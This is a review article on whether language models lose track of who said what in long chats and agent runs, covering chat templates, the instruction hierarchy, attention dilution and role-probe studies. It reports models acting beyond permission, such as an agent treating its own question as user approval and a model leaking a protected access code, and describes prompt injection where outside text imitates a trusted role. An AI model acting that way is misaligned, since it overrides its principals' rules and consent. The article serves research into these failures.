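# Whether language models lose track of who said what as conversations and agent runs grow longer

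## How a model is told who is speaking

Role attribution means identifying who wrote each part of the text a language model is working from. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude works with text from the company that deployed it, the person typing, the web pages and programs it has consulted, and its own earlier replies. These sources don't deserve equal trust, and "delete the old backups" means something different coming from each. Users have reported that assistants sometimes get the source wrong, seemingly more often in long sessions. It is hard to tell whether length is the cause, because a model that has mistaken the speaker often produces the same output as one that has lost the instruction or one that has kept it but disobeyed it.

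### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Its context window is the fixed maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Models trained on conversations work the same way. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, writes in its guide *Chat templates*, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens, though!"

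The application stores the chat as a list of messages, each with content and a role, which is the source assigned to it. A chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model, turns the list into one string and marks each message's role by putting special tokens, called role tags, around it. Role tags differ between models, even between two trained from the same base, and a model given the wrong ones performs far worse.

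Suppose a company sets up an assistant to look after its office laptops. The model receives the conversation as one continuous sequence, with markers that show where each message begins and ends and whether it is a system, user, assistant, or tool message. The system message reads, "You maintain this laptop. Never delete a file unless the user agrees." Next comes the user message, "I'm out of disk space, can you help?" An assistant message then contains a request to a program that lists files, and a tool message contains the result, "holiday_video, 41 GB; report, 2 MB". The sequence ends with a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model writes the continuation. Hugging Face warns that if the template leaves out this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

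A language model receives every speaker's words in a single stream. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that even the model's own reasoning arrives in that stream. The model can tell who said what only from the tags and from the wording and position of each passage.

The tags can also be wrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the application sets the roles, and developers may send "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote. A role therefore shows the source the application assigned, which may not be the true author. If the software puts a user tag on the model's own text, the model can read the tag correctly and still credit the wrong party.

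### What each role may command

System text carries standing instructions from whoever runs the service. User text carries requests, assistant text is the model's own past output, and tool text is whatever a program or web page returned. Many models also write working notes, called reasoning, before the answer. The details vary between formats. In OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the template for the open-weight gpt-oss models, the "system" message holds settings such as the date, and a separate "developer" message holds what most people call the system prompt. Reasoning in this format is assistant text on a separately marked channel and has no role of its own.

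Roles also determine which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. Under the instruction hierarchy, which models learn in training, system text outranks user text, and user text outranks tool output. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. In its example, a system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, so the model should refuse when a user asks for it.

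They also state the rule exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting down from the highest. Then $B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$ if that overlap is not empty, and $B_i = B_{i-1}$ otherwise. In the PIN case, only replies that keep the number secret satisfy the system message, and only replies that reveal it satisfy the user's request. The overlap is empty, so the rule discards the request. If the user had asked for an answer in Spanish instead, both instructions would apply.

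This procedure can't start until each instruction has a role. The *Model Spec* adds that a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of the same rank. So if a model took the PIN request for system text, the request would override any earlier system instruction it conflicted with. The model would be applying the hierarchy correctly, but to an instruction with the wrong role.

OpenAI's documents differ on the bottom of the ranking. The Harmony guide places assistant text above tool text, while the *Model Spec* gives neither any authority by default. Under the *Model Spec*, then, nothing the model wrote earlier can count as permission for what it does now. The model can still act on tool text when a higher-ranking speaker's request calls for it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email that asks for a release date, which the model should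 treat as mere data if the user wanted a summary of the inbox but act on if the user wanted the emails answered. A model therefore needs to know the source of a passage to decide what to do with it, but the source alone isn't enough.

Models learn the hierarchy through training, to varying degrees, rather than having it built into their architecture. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini extra training on conflicts between roles, its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They chose tasks whose instructions were easy to carry out, because failure on a hard task may only mean that the model couldn't do it.

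### Harnesses and agents

The program around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the history. When the model writes a message addressed to a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result under the tool role and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

In an ordinary chat, the user writes every other message. An agent, a model that works through a task with tools, may get one message from the user and then call tools hundreds of times. The record of such a run, called its trajectory, consists mostly of the model's own plans and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Much of this text reads like instructions ("now run the tests", "next, remove the old version"), although no user wrote it. A long trajectory therefore gives the model more chances to mistake its own words for the user's than a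 chat of the same length does.

The harness also controls what is removed from the context. When a conversation outgrows the context window, ChatGPT truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not be aware of this. According to the Harmony guide, developers should drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but keep it while tool calls are under way. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) relays Anthropic's account of a bug in how its coding agent, Claude Code, removed old reasoning. A change on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". The model was not at fault, so a user's impression that a model has lost track of a conversation isn't enough to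 show that the model is the cause.

### Three failures with the same output

Go back to the laptop, and suppose the assistant deletes the holiday video although the user never agreed.

Misattribution occurs when a model mistakes who said something, for example by taking its own question for the user's approval. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) reports that Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and then treated the question as the user's go-ahead. Dwyer first blamed the harness for labelling messages wrongly, but later noted that readers doubted this because people had seen similar behaviour with other interfaces and models.

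Alternatively, the model may have forgotten the rule about deleting files, meaning it can't state the rule when asked what rules apply. This happens either because the harness has cut the rule from the context or because the model fails to find it in a crowded context.

The remaining possibility is that the model disobeys. It can state the rule and identify the system message as its source, but it deletes the video anyway. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's examples, a system message contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear in the reply, then included the code in the reply.

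An observer who sees only that the video was deleted can't tell which of the three cases occurred. Ye and colleagues raise the same problem with experiments that move an instruction from one role to another and find the output unchanged. The model may have misperceived the role, or it may have perceived the role correctly and ignored the hierarchy.

Researchers can get further by copying the conversation at the moment of interest and putting a question to the copy, so that the question doesn't act as a reminder in the original. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave one copy the next task and asked the other to restate the standing rule. In 88.6% of the failures they observed, the model could restate the rule that it was breaking. (Without the weakest of the seven models the figure is 84.4%.)

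*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found the same split in research proposals that a simulated user kept asking the model to improve. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs that departed from a constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Every model's share was higher when GPT-5.4 judged. Opus rated 91.1% of these departures as a constraint stretched, one step short of clear violation. Kruthof cautions that the brief was still in the context, so a correct restatement shows that the model could read the constraints but doesn't test its memory.

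These results make forgetting an unlikely explanation for most of the failures in both studies. They provide much less evidence about misattribution, because neither restatement question covered who had set the rule. A model that repeated a rule word for word but credited it to the wrong speaker would be counted the same way as a model that identified the speaker correctly and disobeyed.

### What "longer" can mean

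A conversation can grow in tokens without growing in turns, as when a user pastes a long contract into the first message. It can also grow in turns while the user adds hardly anything new. Kruthof compared a condition in which the user's follow-ups just said "Continue." with one in which the user pressed for novelty and additions over the same six turns. Adherence to the constraints was about a third of a point lower under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 4, and adjusting for the length of the final proposal barely changed the difference. Since the number of turns was the same, the drop came from what the turns contained.

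Dependence between steps is a separate problem from length. In a long chat made up of unrelated questions, an error in one answer need not affect the next, but each step in an agent's run builds on earlier ones. If the model wrongly records at step 12 that the user approved a deletion, that approval becomes part of the written history and every later step inherits it. Errors in such a run could therefore grow with length even if the model's ability to read role tags stayed constant.

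Distance is the amount of text between a passage and the point where the model has to use it, and it can grow even within a single reply. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that the most fragile instructions were those to be followed at the end of a response. Compliance with one such instruction fell by 50% in a DeepSeek model. By the time a model has to follow an instruction like this, it has already written hundreds of tokens on the task itself.

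If these kinds of length do harm, they probably do it in different ways. Attention dilution, in which a fixed text receives a smaller share of a model's attention as other text is added, depends on the number of tokens, while inherited error depends on the number of steps. A study of long dialogues can also easily find no effect of length. The models Zhu and Yuan tested gave satisfactory answers in an average of 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Their main benchmark therefore shows many failures in multi-turn dialogue but almost no overall decline over those turns, though one model lost ten points.

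### The test that would settle it

A test of the effect of length would keep one message and its role tag fixed, vary only the amount of other text, and directly measure which role the model assigns to the message at each length. The added text should be dull, with no instructions, no pressure, and nothing that repeats the message or hints at its source.

Text added before the message and text added after it need separate tests. In the standard design of these models, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Earlier padding can therefore change how the model represents the message, while later padding can change only how later tokens use that representation. Measurements taken on the message's own tokens would be the same however much text followed, so a test of later padding has to measure while the model is writing its reply.

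An experimenter could measure attribution with a role probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the assigned role from the model's internal states, or by asking the model who is speaking in a copy of the conversation. Both methods need the same words to appear under each role tag in turn, because otherwise a model could answer "user" correctly just because the sentence sounds like something a user would type. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on identical text under five different roles for this reason. The experimenter should also record, at the same lengths, whether the model can restate the instruction and whether it complies. A fall in attribution while recall holds steady, rather than a fall in compliance alone, would be good evidence that length weakens the model's ability to track who said what.

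Kariyappa and Suh come close to testing whether models lose track of who said what as conversations grow. They kept a system instruction and a conflicting user message fixed and inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between them, with 541 rule-following cases at each depth. The models generally violated the instruction hierarchy more often as the gap widened. But the inserted exchanges add tokens, turns and distance at once, so the test can't separate their effects. When Kariyappa and Suh sorted the failures by reading the models' reasoning, they also put wrongly identified sources in the same category as overlooked conflicts and wrong rankings, so they have no separate count of misattributions.

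In a smaller but more suggestive trial of theirs, the system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, to answer only in English, and the last message asked for French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% with one inserted exchange to zero with eight. Yet when asked to look for a conflict, the same model found it almost every time. This looks like disobedience, but it isn't proof, because a prompt that points the model to the conflict may restore a grasp of the sources that it lacked while writing its answer.

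## Theory: why early text loses influence as the context grows

A common explanation for trouble in long conversations is that the model's attention to early text shrinks as the context grows. The arithmetic behind this is simple and sound, but it's much less clear why this would make a model credit a message to the wrong speaker.

"Attention" is a technical term here. A language model computes an internal state for every token, which is a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads update the state at one token by mixing in information from the tokens before it. A head computes a score for each available token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The standard rule for doing so is softmax:

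$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. Since the weights add up to 1, any weight given to a new token reduces the total left for the older ones.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a system prompt has $P$ tokens and $t$ other tokens follow it. Let $a$ be the average of $e^z$ over the prompt's tokens and $b$ the average over the others. The prompt's attention share, the fraction of the head's weight that falls on it, is then $Pa/(Pa+tb)$. Dividing through by $b$ and writing $a/b$ as $e^m$ gives

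$$\text{share} = \frac{P e^m}{P e^m + t}$$

The number $m$ is the prompt's average score advantage (strictly, the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages). If $m = 0$, the head favours the prompt's tokens no more than any others, and the share is simply the fraction of the text that the prompt makes up. For a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, the formula gives:

| Other tokens | Share if m = 0 | Share if m = 3 | m needed for a 50% share |
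|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% | 0 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 99,000 | 1% | 17% | 4.6 |

An advantage of 3 means that each prompt token gets about 20 times the weight of an average other token. Even so, the prompt ends up with a sixth of the total. Solving the formula for $m$ shows what it would take to hold the share at a constant value $s$:

$$m = \ln t - \ln P + \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

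So $m$ has to grow with the logarithm of $t$, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in the other text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same requirement for a single relevant token among many irrelevant ones.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *LaPA²* that the share must eventually fall in proportion to $1/t$ whenever $e^m$ stays below some fixed ceiling. They also placed short prefixes in front of a text to set its sentiment or topic, and found that attention on the prefix fell roughly as $1/t$ as the model wrote. The prefix's control over the text weakened too. In texts of 512 tokens, 92.5% of first halves had the requested sentiment but only 74.9% of second halves did. In texts half as long, the gap was under three percentage points.

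The logarithmic rule assumes that the added text is, on average, no better a match for the head than the existing text. Long texts may break this assumption, because they contain more tokens that happen to resemble the one the head should find. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) models this with random tokens and finds that keeping attention on a few tokens requires multiplying the scores by a power of the length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) makes other assumptions about the tokens and gets the logarithm or its square root instead. Designers can build such a factor into a model, as *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed, but *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor can't suit every head. Averaging $m$ over a model's heads could likewise hide a few that still attend strongly to the prompt.

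### Attention in a chat model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) published an early measurement of the effect in conversation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, and recorded the share of its attention that one copy gave to its system prompt while writing. The published curves come from a single attention head in LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, over 12 conversations. That share stayed roughly flat within each reply and dropped sharply between replies.

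Uniform dilution, the case $m = 0$, doesn't predict this pattern, because under it every added token lowers the share a little, whoever wrote it. Dilution can explain some of the flatness, since one reply late in a conversation adds only a small fraction to the text. But then a message of similar length from the other chatbot should also cause only a small drop, and the drops were large. In the formula, $m$ must have fallen when the other speaker's text came in. The size of the drop therefore depended on who wrote the added text as well as how much there was, or on something that goes along with a change of speaker, such as the tags that open a new turn.

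Li and colleagues explain the pattern with geometry. A model's internal states tend to point in similar directions, so they occupy a narrow cone. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of earlier states, with positive weights. This sum stays inside the cone if the head's own transformation keeps vectors there, which the proof assumes. Text that the model writes should therefore stay close to the directions of its system prompt. Another speaker's words can point outside the cone and widen it, so that the system prompt fills a smaller part of it.

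This argument is a plausible explanation of why the model's own words would do less harm, but a weak proof. It leaves out several parts of the network and treats the user's words as random directions. Even with these simplifications, it guarantees that the cone fills the whole space only after about $4D$ random tokens, where $D$ is the number of values in each state. For LLaMA2-70B, that is about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's context limit. The argument also compares the sizes of cones without deriving an attention share.

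More recently, *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) reports that attention to any single past turn decreases as a dialogue gets longer. The evidence that this affects behaviour is weaker. Li and colleagues found that compliance with system prompts also fell, but they say only that the two declines occurred together, and *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off, which one would not expect from dilution alone. The version of LLaMA2-7B trained on human feedback gave its system prompt more attention than the version without that training, so the architecture alone does not determine $m$, and its value in a 2023 model is a poor guide to its value now.

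### What remains of a prompt in the model's states

An attention share shows where a head's weight goes, which measures influence only indirectly. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured influence directly by giving a model two different prompts, following each with identical text, and comparing the model's internal states along that text. Any difference between the states had to come from the prompts. Some pairs of prompts differed in one word, others were paraphrases or translations of each other, and others were unrelated sentences.

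The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is now the number of tokens since the prompt. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share falls with an $\alpha$ of 1, while an $\alpha$ of 0 would mean no fading. In trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At those rates, a tenfold increase in distance leaves between 20% and 28% of the difference, compared with 10% for $\alpha = 1$.

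A bigger difference between prompts mostly meant a bigger effect at the start, but it had little influence on how fast that effect faded. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model, $\alpha$ was 0.69 when a single word changed and 0.70 when the prompts were two unrelated sentences. The effect of a paraphrase faded more slowly, with $\alpha$ at 0.59.

In untrained models with random weights, $\alpha$ was between about 0.2 and 0.5, so the prompt's influence faded more slowly than in trained models. Two routes by which a prompt can affect a distant token help explain this. On the direct route, an attention head at the distant token draws on the prompt. On the relayed route, it draws on a token in between that already carries information from the prompt. In untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared late difference beyond the first layer, and it hardly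 faded in the deeper layers. Training weakened the relay within roughly the first billion tokens of training text. In the fully trained model, relay made up about half, but the direct and relayed parts partly cancel there, and Xiang considers only their sum reliable.

Attention weights are a poor proxy for influence, partly because tokens in between may pass on the prompt's content, and this isn't counted in a tally of attention to the prompt. Another reason is attention sinks, which are tokens that get a lot of weight in trained models but carry no information specific to the prompt. They often include the first token and some punctuation. Since a system prompt sits at the start of the context, a head may seem to attend to it strongly while using none of its instructions, and the LLaMA2-7B curves can't rule this out.

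Xiang also tested whether dilution causes the fading by adding a bonus to the scores of the prompt's tokens. The bonus grew with the logarithm of the length, as the share formula requires. In trained Pythia-160m, this reduced $\alpha$ from between 0.56 and 0.98, depending on the layer, to between 0.11 and 0.29. An equally strong bonus on the text just after the prompt had a smaller effect. In the last measured layer, that bonus reduced $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.53, while the bonus on the prompt reduced it to 0.25. The intervention made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, so the altered model differs somewhat from the original, but the result is good evidence that dilution causes most of the fading in this network.

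### The theorem and its reach

Xiang proves an upper bound on the difference between the two sets of states. For a model with $L$ layers, the difference $\delta$ in the final layer satisfies

$$\delta(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the model but not on $t$ or $P$. The logarithmic factor comes from relay, with at most one power for each layer after the first. The proof covers models that use softmax attention over all earlier text, and it has two conditions. The attention scores must be bounded, which follows from the way these models rescale their states before attention. The states must also stay clear of zero before that rescaling, which Xiang checked on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens but did not prove. Models with sliding windows, where each token can draw only on a fixed number of recent ones, fall outside the theorem, and so do models whose scores grow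 with length.

It follows that, given the text in between, the prompt's effect on the next token eventually vanishes. But an instruction can still shape a conversation indirectly, through the text it has already influenced. If a system prompt asks for French, the first reply will be in French, and later replies can continue in French because the earlier ones did. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the output after 512 tokens, with 81% to 84% accuracy, but could no longer identify changed details, paraphrases or genre.

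At the lengths people use, though, the bound is too loose to be useful. It becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores a head assigns. In trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18 in the early layers and larger in the deep layers. With a gap of 17 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the text would have to be much longer than 24 billion tokens.

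A head with an advantage of $m = 10$, well within the gap in those figures, would still give a 1,000-token prompt over 99% of its attention weight after 99,000 other tokens. Softmax therefore forces early text to fade as the context grows without limit, but not within any context window now in use. How much early text fades at 100,000 tokens depends on what the heads have learned, which can only be determined by measurement.

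Xiang's own measurements don't reach that far. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, the texts ran to at most 2,048 tokens, and people had written the continuations. (In a preliminary run, model-written text gave values of $\alpha$ within 0.1 of the others.) The trained models had learned from general text, with no dialogue training. Xiang leaves open whether the system prompt's influence fades at a different rate in a chat model, which has been trained to treat system text as special.

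### Why the middle may fare worse than the start

In some theories, however, the earliest text has an advantage. Information flows only forward through the text, so the first token influences every later one, both directly and through the tokens in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of attention layers, influence concentrates on the first token as the number of layers grows.

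This doesn't contradict Xiang's theorem, because Wu and colleagues keep the length fixed and add layers, while Xiang keeps the layers fixed and adds text. Real models lie between these limits. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that modern large models don't show the predicted collapse onto the first token, and adds residual connections to the analysis, which carry each token's own state past the attention step.

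Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out how the two effects combine in a network with random weights. Influence on the last token is high for the opening of the text, low through the middle and very high at the end. Chowdhury found this U shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model given 2,048 tokens, and it remained in the trained version, with sharp local peaks added by training. Chowdhury measured how sensitive the final state is to each position, and doesn't claim that this translates directly into accuracy.

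If the pattern carries over to conversations, a system prompt is in a better position than most of what follows it. For the assistant that looks after office laptops, the rule against deleting files without the user's agreement comes at the very start, while the user's remark in turn 12 of 40, "you can delete the old report, but keep the video", is in the weak middle. The assistant would then be more likely to lose track of what the user agreed to than of the rule requiring agreement.

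### From lost influence to a lost speaker

None of this yet explains misattribution, because dilution weakens everything about an old message together. If later tokens draw less on the user's remark about the video, they take in less of its wording and less of the information that it came from the user, so the remark would naturally stop mattering. To misattribute it, the model has to keep the words but lose or replace the speaker. Neither the share formula nor Xiang's theorem treats the words and the speaker differently. The theorem implies that if two prompts differ only in their role tags, the difference eventually stops affecting the next token, but it implies the same for any changed word. Xiang didn't test changed tags.

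There are also good reasons to expect the record of who spoke to survive. Every turn has its own role tag, so the model doesn't have to carry the speaker's identity forward from the start of the conversation. Later text also can't change the states of an earlier turn, so if the model marked a message as the user's when first processing it, that mark is still there 100,000 tokens later. A model can also pay little attention to a message and still be able to recall it. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o could often repeat instructions that it had failed to follow.

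A growing context may therefore damage role attribution because the model marks the roles of new turns weakly or reads old marks poorly, or because the harness rewrites the record.

Weak marking would happen as the model takes in a new message. The message's tokens have to get their role from a tag of perhaps five tokens, which competes with everything else in the context. By the share formula, a head needs an advantage of 5.3 to give the tag half its attention weight against 1,000 other tokens, and 9.9 against 100,000. The tag's closeness helps. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in Google's Gemma 7B that attend mainly to the current or previous token. Such a head could pass the role from one token to the next.

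But nearness isn't complete protection. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) analyses a head that picks out the token a fixed number of places back. As the text grows, the head's attention still peaks at the right place, but the weight there falls as

$$\frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $L$ is now the length of the text and $\bar r$ is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target. The decline would stop if scores kept dropping steeply with distance, because distant tokens would then add almost nothing. In practice the scores flatten out at long distances, so $\bar r$ stays nearly constant and the target loses weight with every token added.

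A weak mark could cause a real misattribution, because the model would have to rely on the wording instead. An agent's note to itself, "now remove the old version", could then be mistaken for a user's request. Ye and colleagues found a hint of weak marking. Their probes assigned text a lower probability of being system text the later it appeared in the context, even when the researchers inserted extra system tags. Some of this weakness may be unrelated to length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a second kind of dilution, in which an early layer's contribution shrinks as later layers add their own, and this happens in short texts too.

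Reading an old mark poorly is a failure of retrieval. The mark is intact, but when the model processes a much later token, it has to find the right message and extract its role. Dilution makes this harder, though it isn't the only obstacle. Hu and colleagues trained small models on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Two of their designs limit dilution by letting each token attend to a fixed number of selected blocks. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, the spread of attention changed by only 0.20 and 0.31 nats (a unit of entropy) in these designs, compared with 2.6 for ordinary attention. Yet at 32,000 tokens, one of them found a planted fact in 100% of cases and the other in 25%. The weaker design no longer ranked the block containing the fact first, so its attention was still concentrated, but on the wrong text.

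Poor ranking may threaten role tracking more than dilution does. Few messages in a long conversation mention the holiday video, so an attention head can find the one that does by its content. But dozens of messages carry a user tag, so the tag alone can't identify the right one. A model could then recover a message's words but attribute them to the wrong speaker, an error that dilution alone doesn't produce. This is a conjecture, since Hu and colleagues tested planted facts, not speakers.

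A harness can also cause the model to lose track of who said what, even if attention works perfectly, by cutting older turns or replacing them with a summary. The model then computes new states from the new text, and the old states that marked the speaker are gone. If the summary reads "deletion of old files approved" and leaves out who approved it, the model can't recover the speaker. This failure also becomes more common in longer conversations, because harnesses rewrite the history when the context fills up. But it should make errors jump when the history is rewritten, whereas dilution should make them increase gradually.

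## Probing experiments: what internal states record about the speaker

If a long context makes a model mark the roles of new messages weakly, that should be visible in its internal states. Two research groups have measured how these states differ between roles. One found that a passage's wording and position can affect the states more than its role tag does. The other found that the tag alone changes the states in a way that some models use to recognise their own messages. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem, partly because both groups tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. But both used short texts, so their extensive evidence on how models record the speaker includes very little about how well that record lasts in a long conversation.

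### How a role probe works

Ordinary chats make poor training data for a role probe because wording correlates with role. Users ask questions, and models' reasoning often contains phrases like "The user wants", so a probe could learn to detect questions without learning anything about role tags.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by taking 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and making five versions of each passage, one in the tags of each role: system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool. In many formats an assistant's answer comes later in the text because it follows a block of reasoning, so they added filler to the other versions to keep position from revealing the role. They then trained one probe per layer on the states of the passages, excluding those of the tags.

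For a token with state $h$, the probe gives role $r$ the probability

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

where the sum runs over all the roles, and the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ come from training. Systemness is this probability for the system role, and Userness is the same for the user role. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a probe can't answer "none of these", even for text that has no tags. A Userness of 90% means that the state looks like the states that user tags produce in neutral text. That isn't quite the same as the model having concluded that the user is speaking.

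The probes had been trained only on web text, but they cleanly separated the roles in a real dialogue, a short exchange with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The user's words averaged 74% Userness, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, and its answers scored 96% as assistant text.

### When the wording and the tag disagree

When Ye and colleagues removed every tag from the tomato conversation, the scores hardly changed (75%, 82% and 92%). They then put the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and answers, inside a single pair of user tags. The reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

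The probes had learned only how tags change the internal states, so wording must change those states in the same directions. Some of the cues are tiny. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts right after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in running text. The token without the space strongly raised the reasoning score by itself, but the one with the space didn't.

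The same thing happened in a larger test with four models and 200 conversations. Ye and colleagues wrapped each conversation in tool tags and looked at the words that users had written:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
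| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in tool tags stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it would have been close to zero if the tags determined it. The tags had even less effect on text the models had written, which scored between 85% and 98% as assistant text inside tool tags.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the models' internal states. The table supports a weaker claim, because percentages near 100 can hide large changes in the odds. In gpt-oss-20b, the odds in favour of the user role were about 330 to 1 in user tags and 7 to 1 in tool tags. These odds are rough because they come from averages. The tool tag had a considerable effect in this model, but the wording had a bigger one. In gpt-oss-120b, the odds were 7.5 to 1 in user tags and 5.8 to 1 in tool tags, so the tag had very little effect.

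High Userness inside a tool message isn't always a mistake either. A tool may return a chat log, and a model summarising it has to represent which lines came from a user. The danger arises if the model also treats those lines as requests to itself.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of this second point. The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B user messages that contained the same command, either to carry out ("Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76.") or to summarise ("Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76."). They switched which use had quotation marks between the probe's training and test data, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probe still distinguished the two uses with an AUC of 0.92 in both models. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random case of one kind above a random case of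 the other, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only length, position, punctuation and similar features got 0.51.

These models therefore represent whether a command should be carried out or only read, regardless of how it sounds. The test was fairly easy because each message included explicit instructions for handling the command, whereas an agent often has only the tag to rely on.

A probe may also read information that the model does not use when it acts. Yu and colleagues took prompts that each called for one of two tools and swapped between them the part of the internal state that lies along the direction separating use of one tool from use of the other. At layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the swap never changed which tool the model chose, but at layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases.

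Ye and colleagues built the role probes to explain attacks in which outside text imitates a trusted role. These attacks succeeded more often when the probes gave the text a high score for the role it imitated. The same doubt applies here, because wording could raise the score and change the model's behaviour by separate routes. Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated parts of the study on gpt-oss-20b and got results that pointed the same way. He then edited the model's states along the probe's direction, which hardly changed its behaviour. But an edit designed specifically to change the model's compliance also had little effect, so the test couldn't show whether the probe's direction influences behaviour. One of the paper's authors replied that the probes' directions measure the model's role feature downstream and are not the cause itself.

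The effect of lengthening a conversation depends heavily on the style of the added text. Each note an agent writes to itself in the style of instructions is another chance for wording to outweigh a tag, while fifty pages of log files may not add any. Ye and colleagues also noticed that when a passage imitated the model's reasoning, its reasoning score started low and rose through the passage. They suggest that confusion could build up over long contexts in the same way, but they didn't test this.

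### Systemness follows position

System messages often have no obvious style of their own, so a model may need another cue to recognise them. An earlier study, *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), found that models fine-tuned to tell system text from user text relied on how close a token was to the start of the text, when they should have used the special tokens that separate the messages.

Ye and colleagues looked for the same shortcut inside gpt-oss-20b. They took 200 conversations, removed the tags and shuffled the turns. At token 100 they inserted the model's standard system prompt, which begins "You are ChatGPT", with its correct tags. If the model relied on tags, Systemness would be low at first and jump at token 100.

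The untagged text at the start scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score then fell almost steadily with position. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Every role appeared at the same positions in the probes' training data, so this link between position and role must come from the model rather than the probes.

The experiment varied where a passage stands, not how much text follows it, so it does not show that system prompts fade as a conversation grows. A system prompt at the start keeps its position after another 100,000 tokens, and since later text can't change earlier states, its tokens keep whatever Systemness they had. The finding does suggest problems for the later part of a very long system prompt and for a system message that arrives mid-conversation. Ye and colleagues offer position as the reason system prompts lose priority as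 they get longer.

The assistant that looks after office laptops has a rule against deleting files without the user's agreement. That rule comes at the start of the context, so it should be safe from this effect. But if the company's software adds a system message at turn 30 saying that the holiday folder is off limits, the model may represent that message as ordinary text from the moment it arrives.

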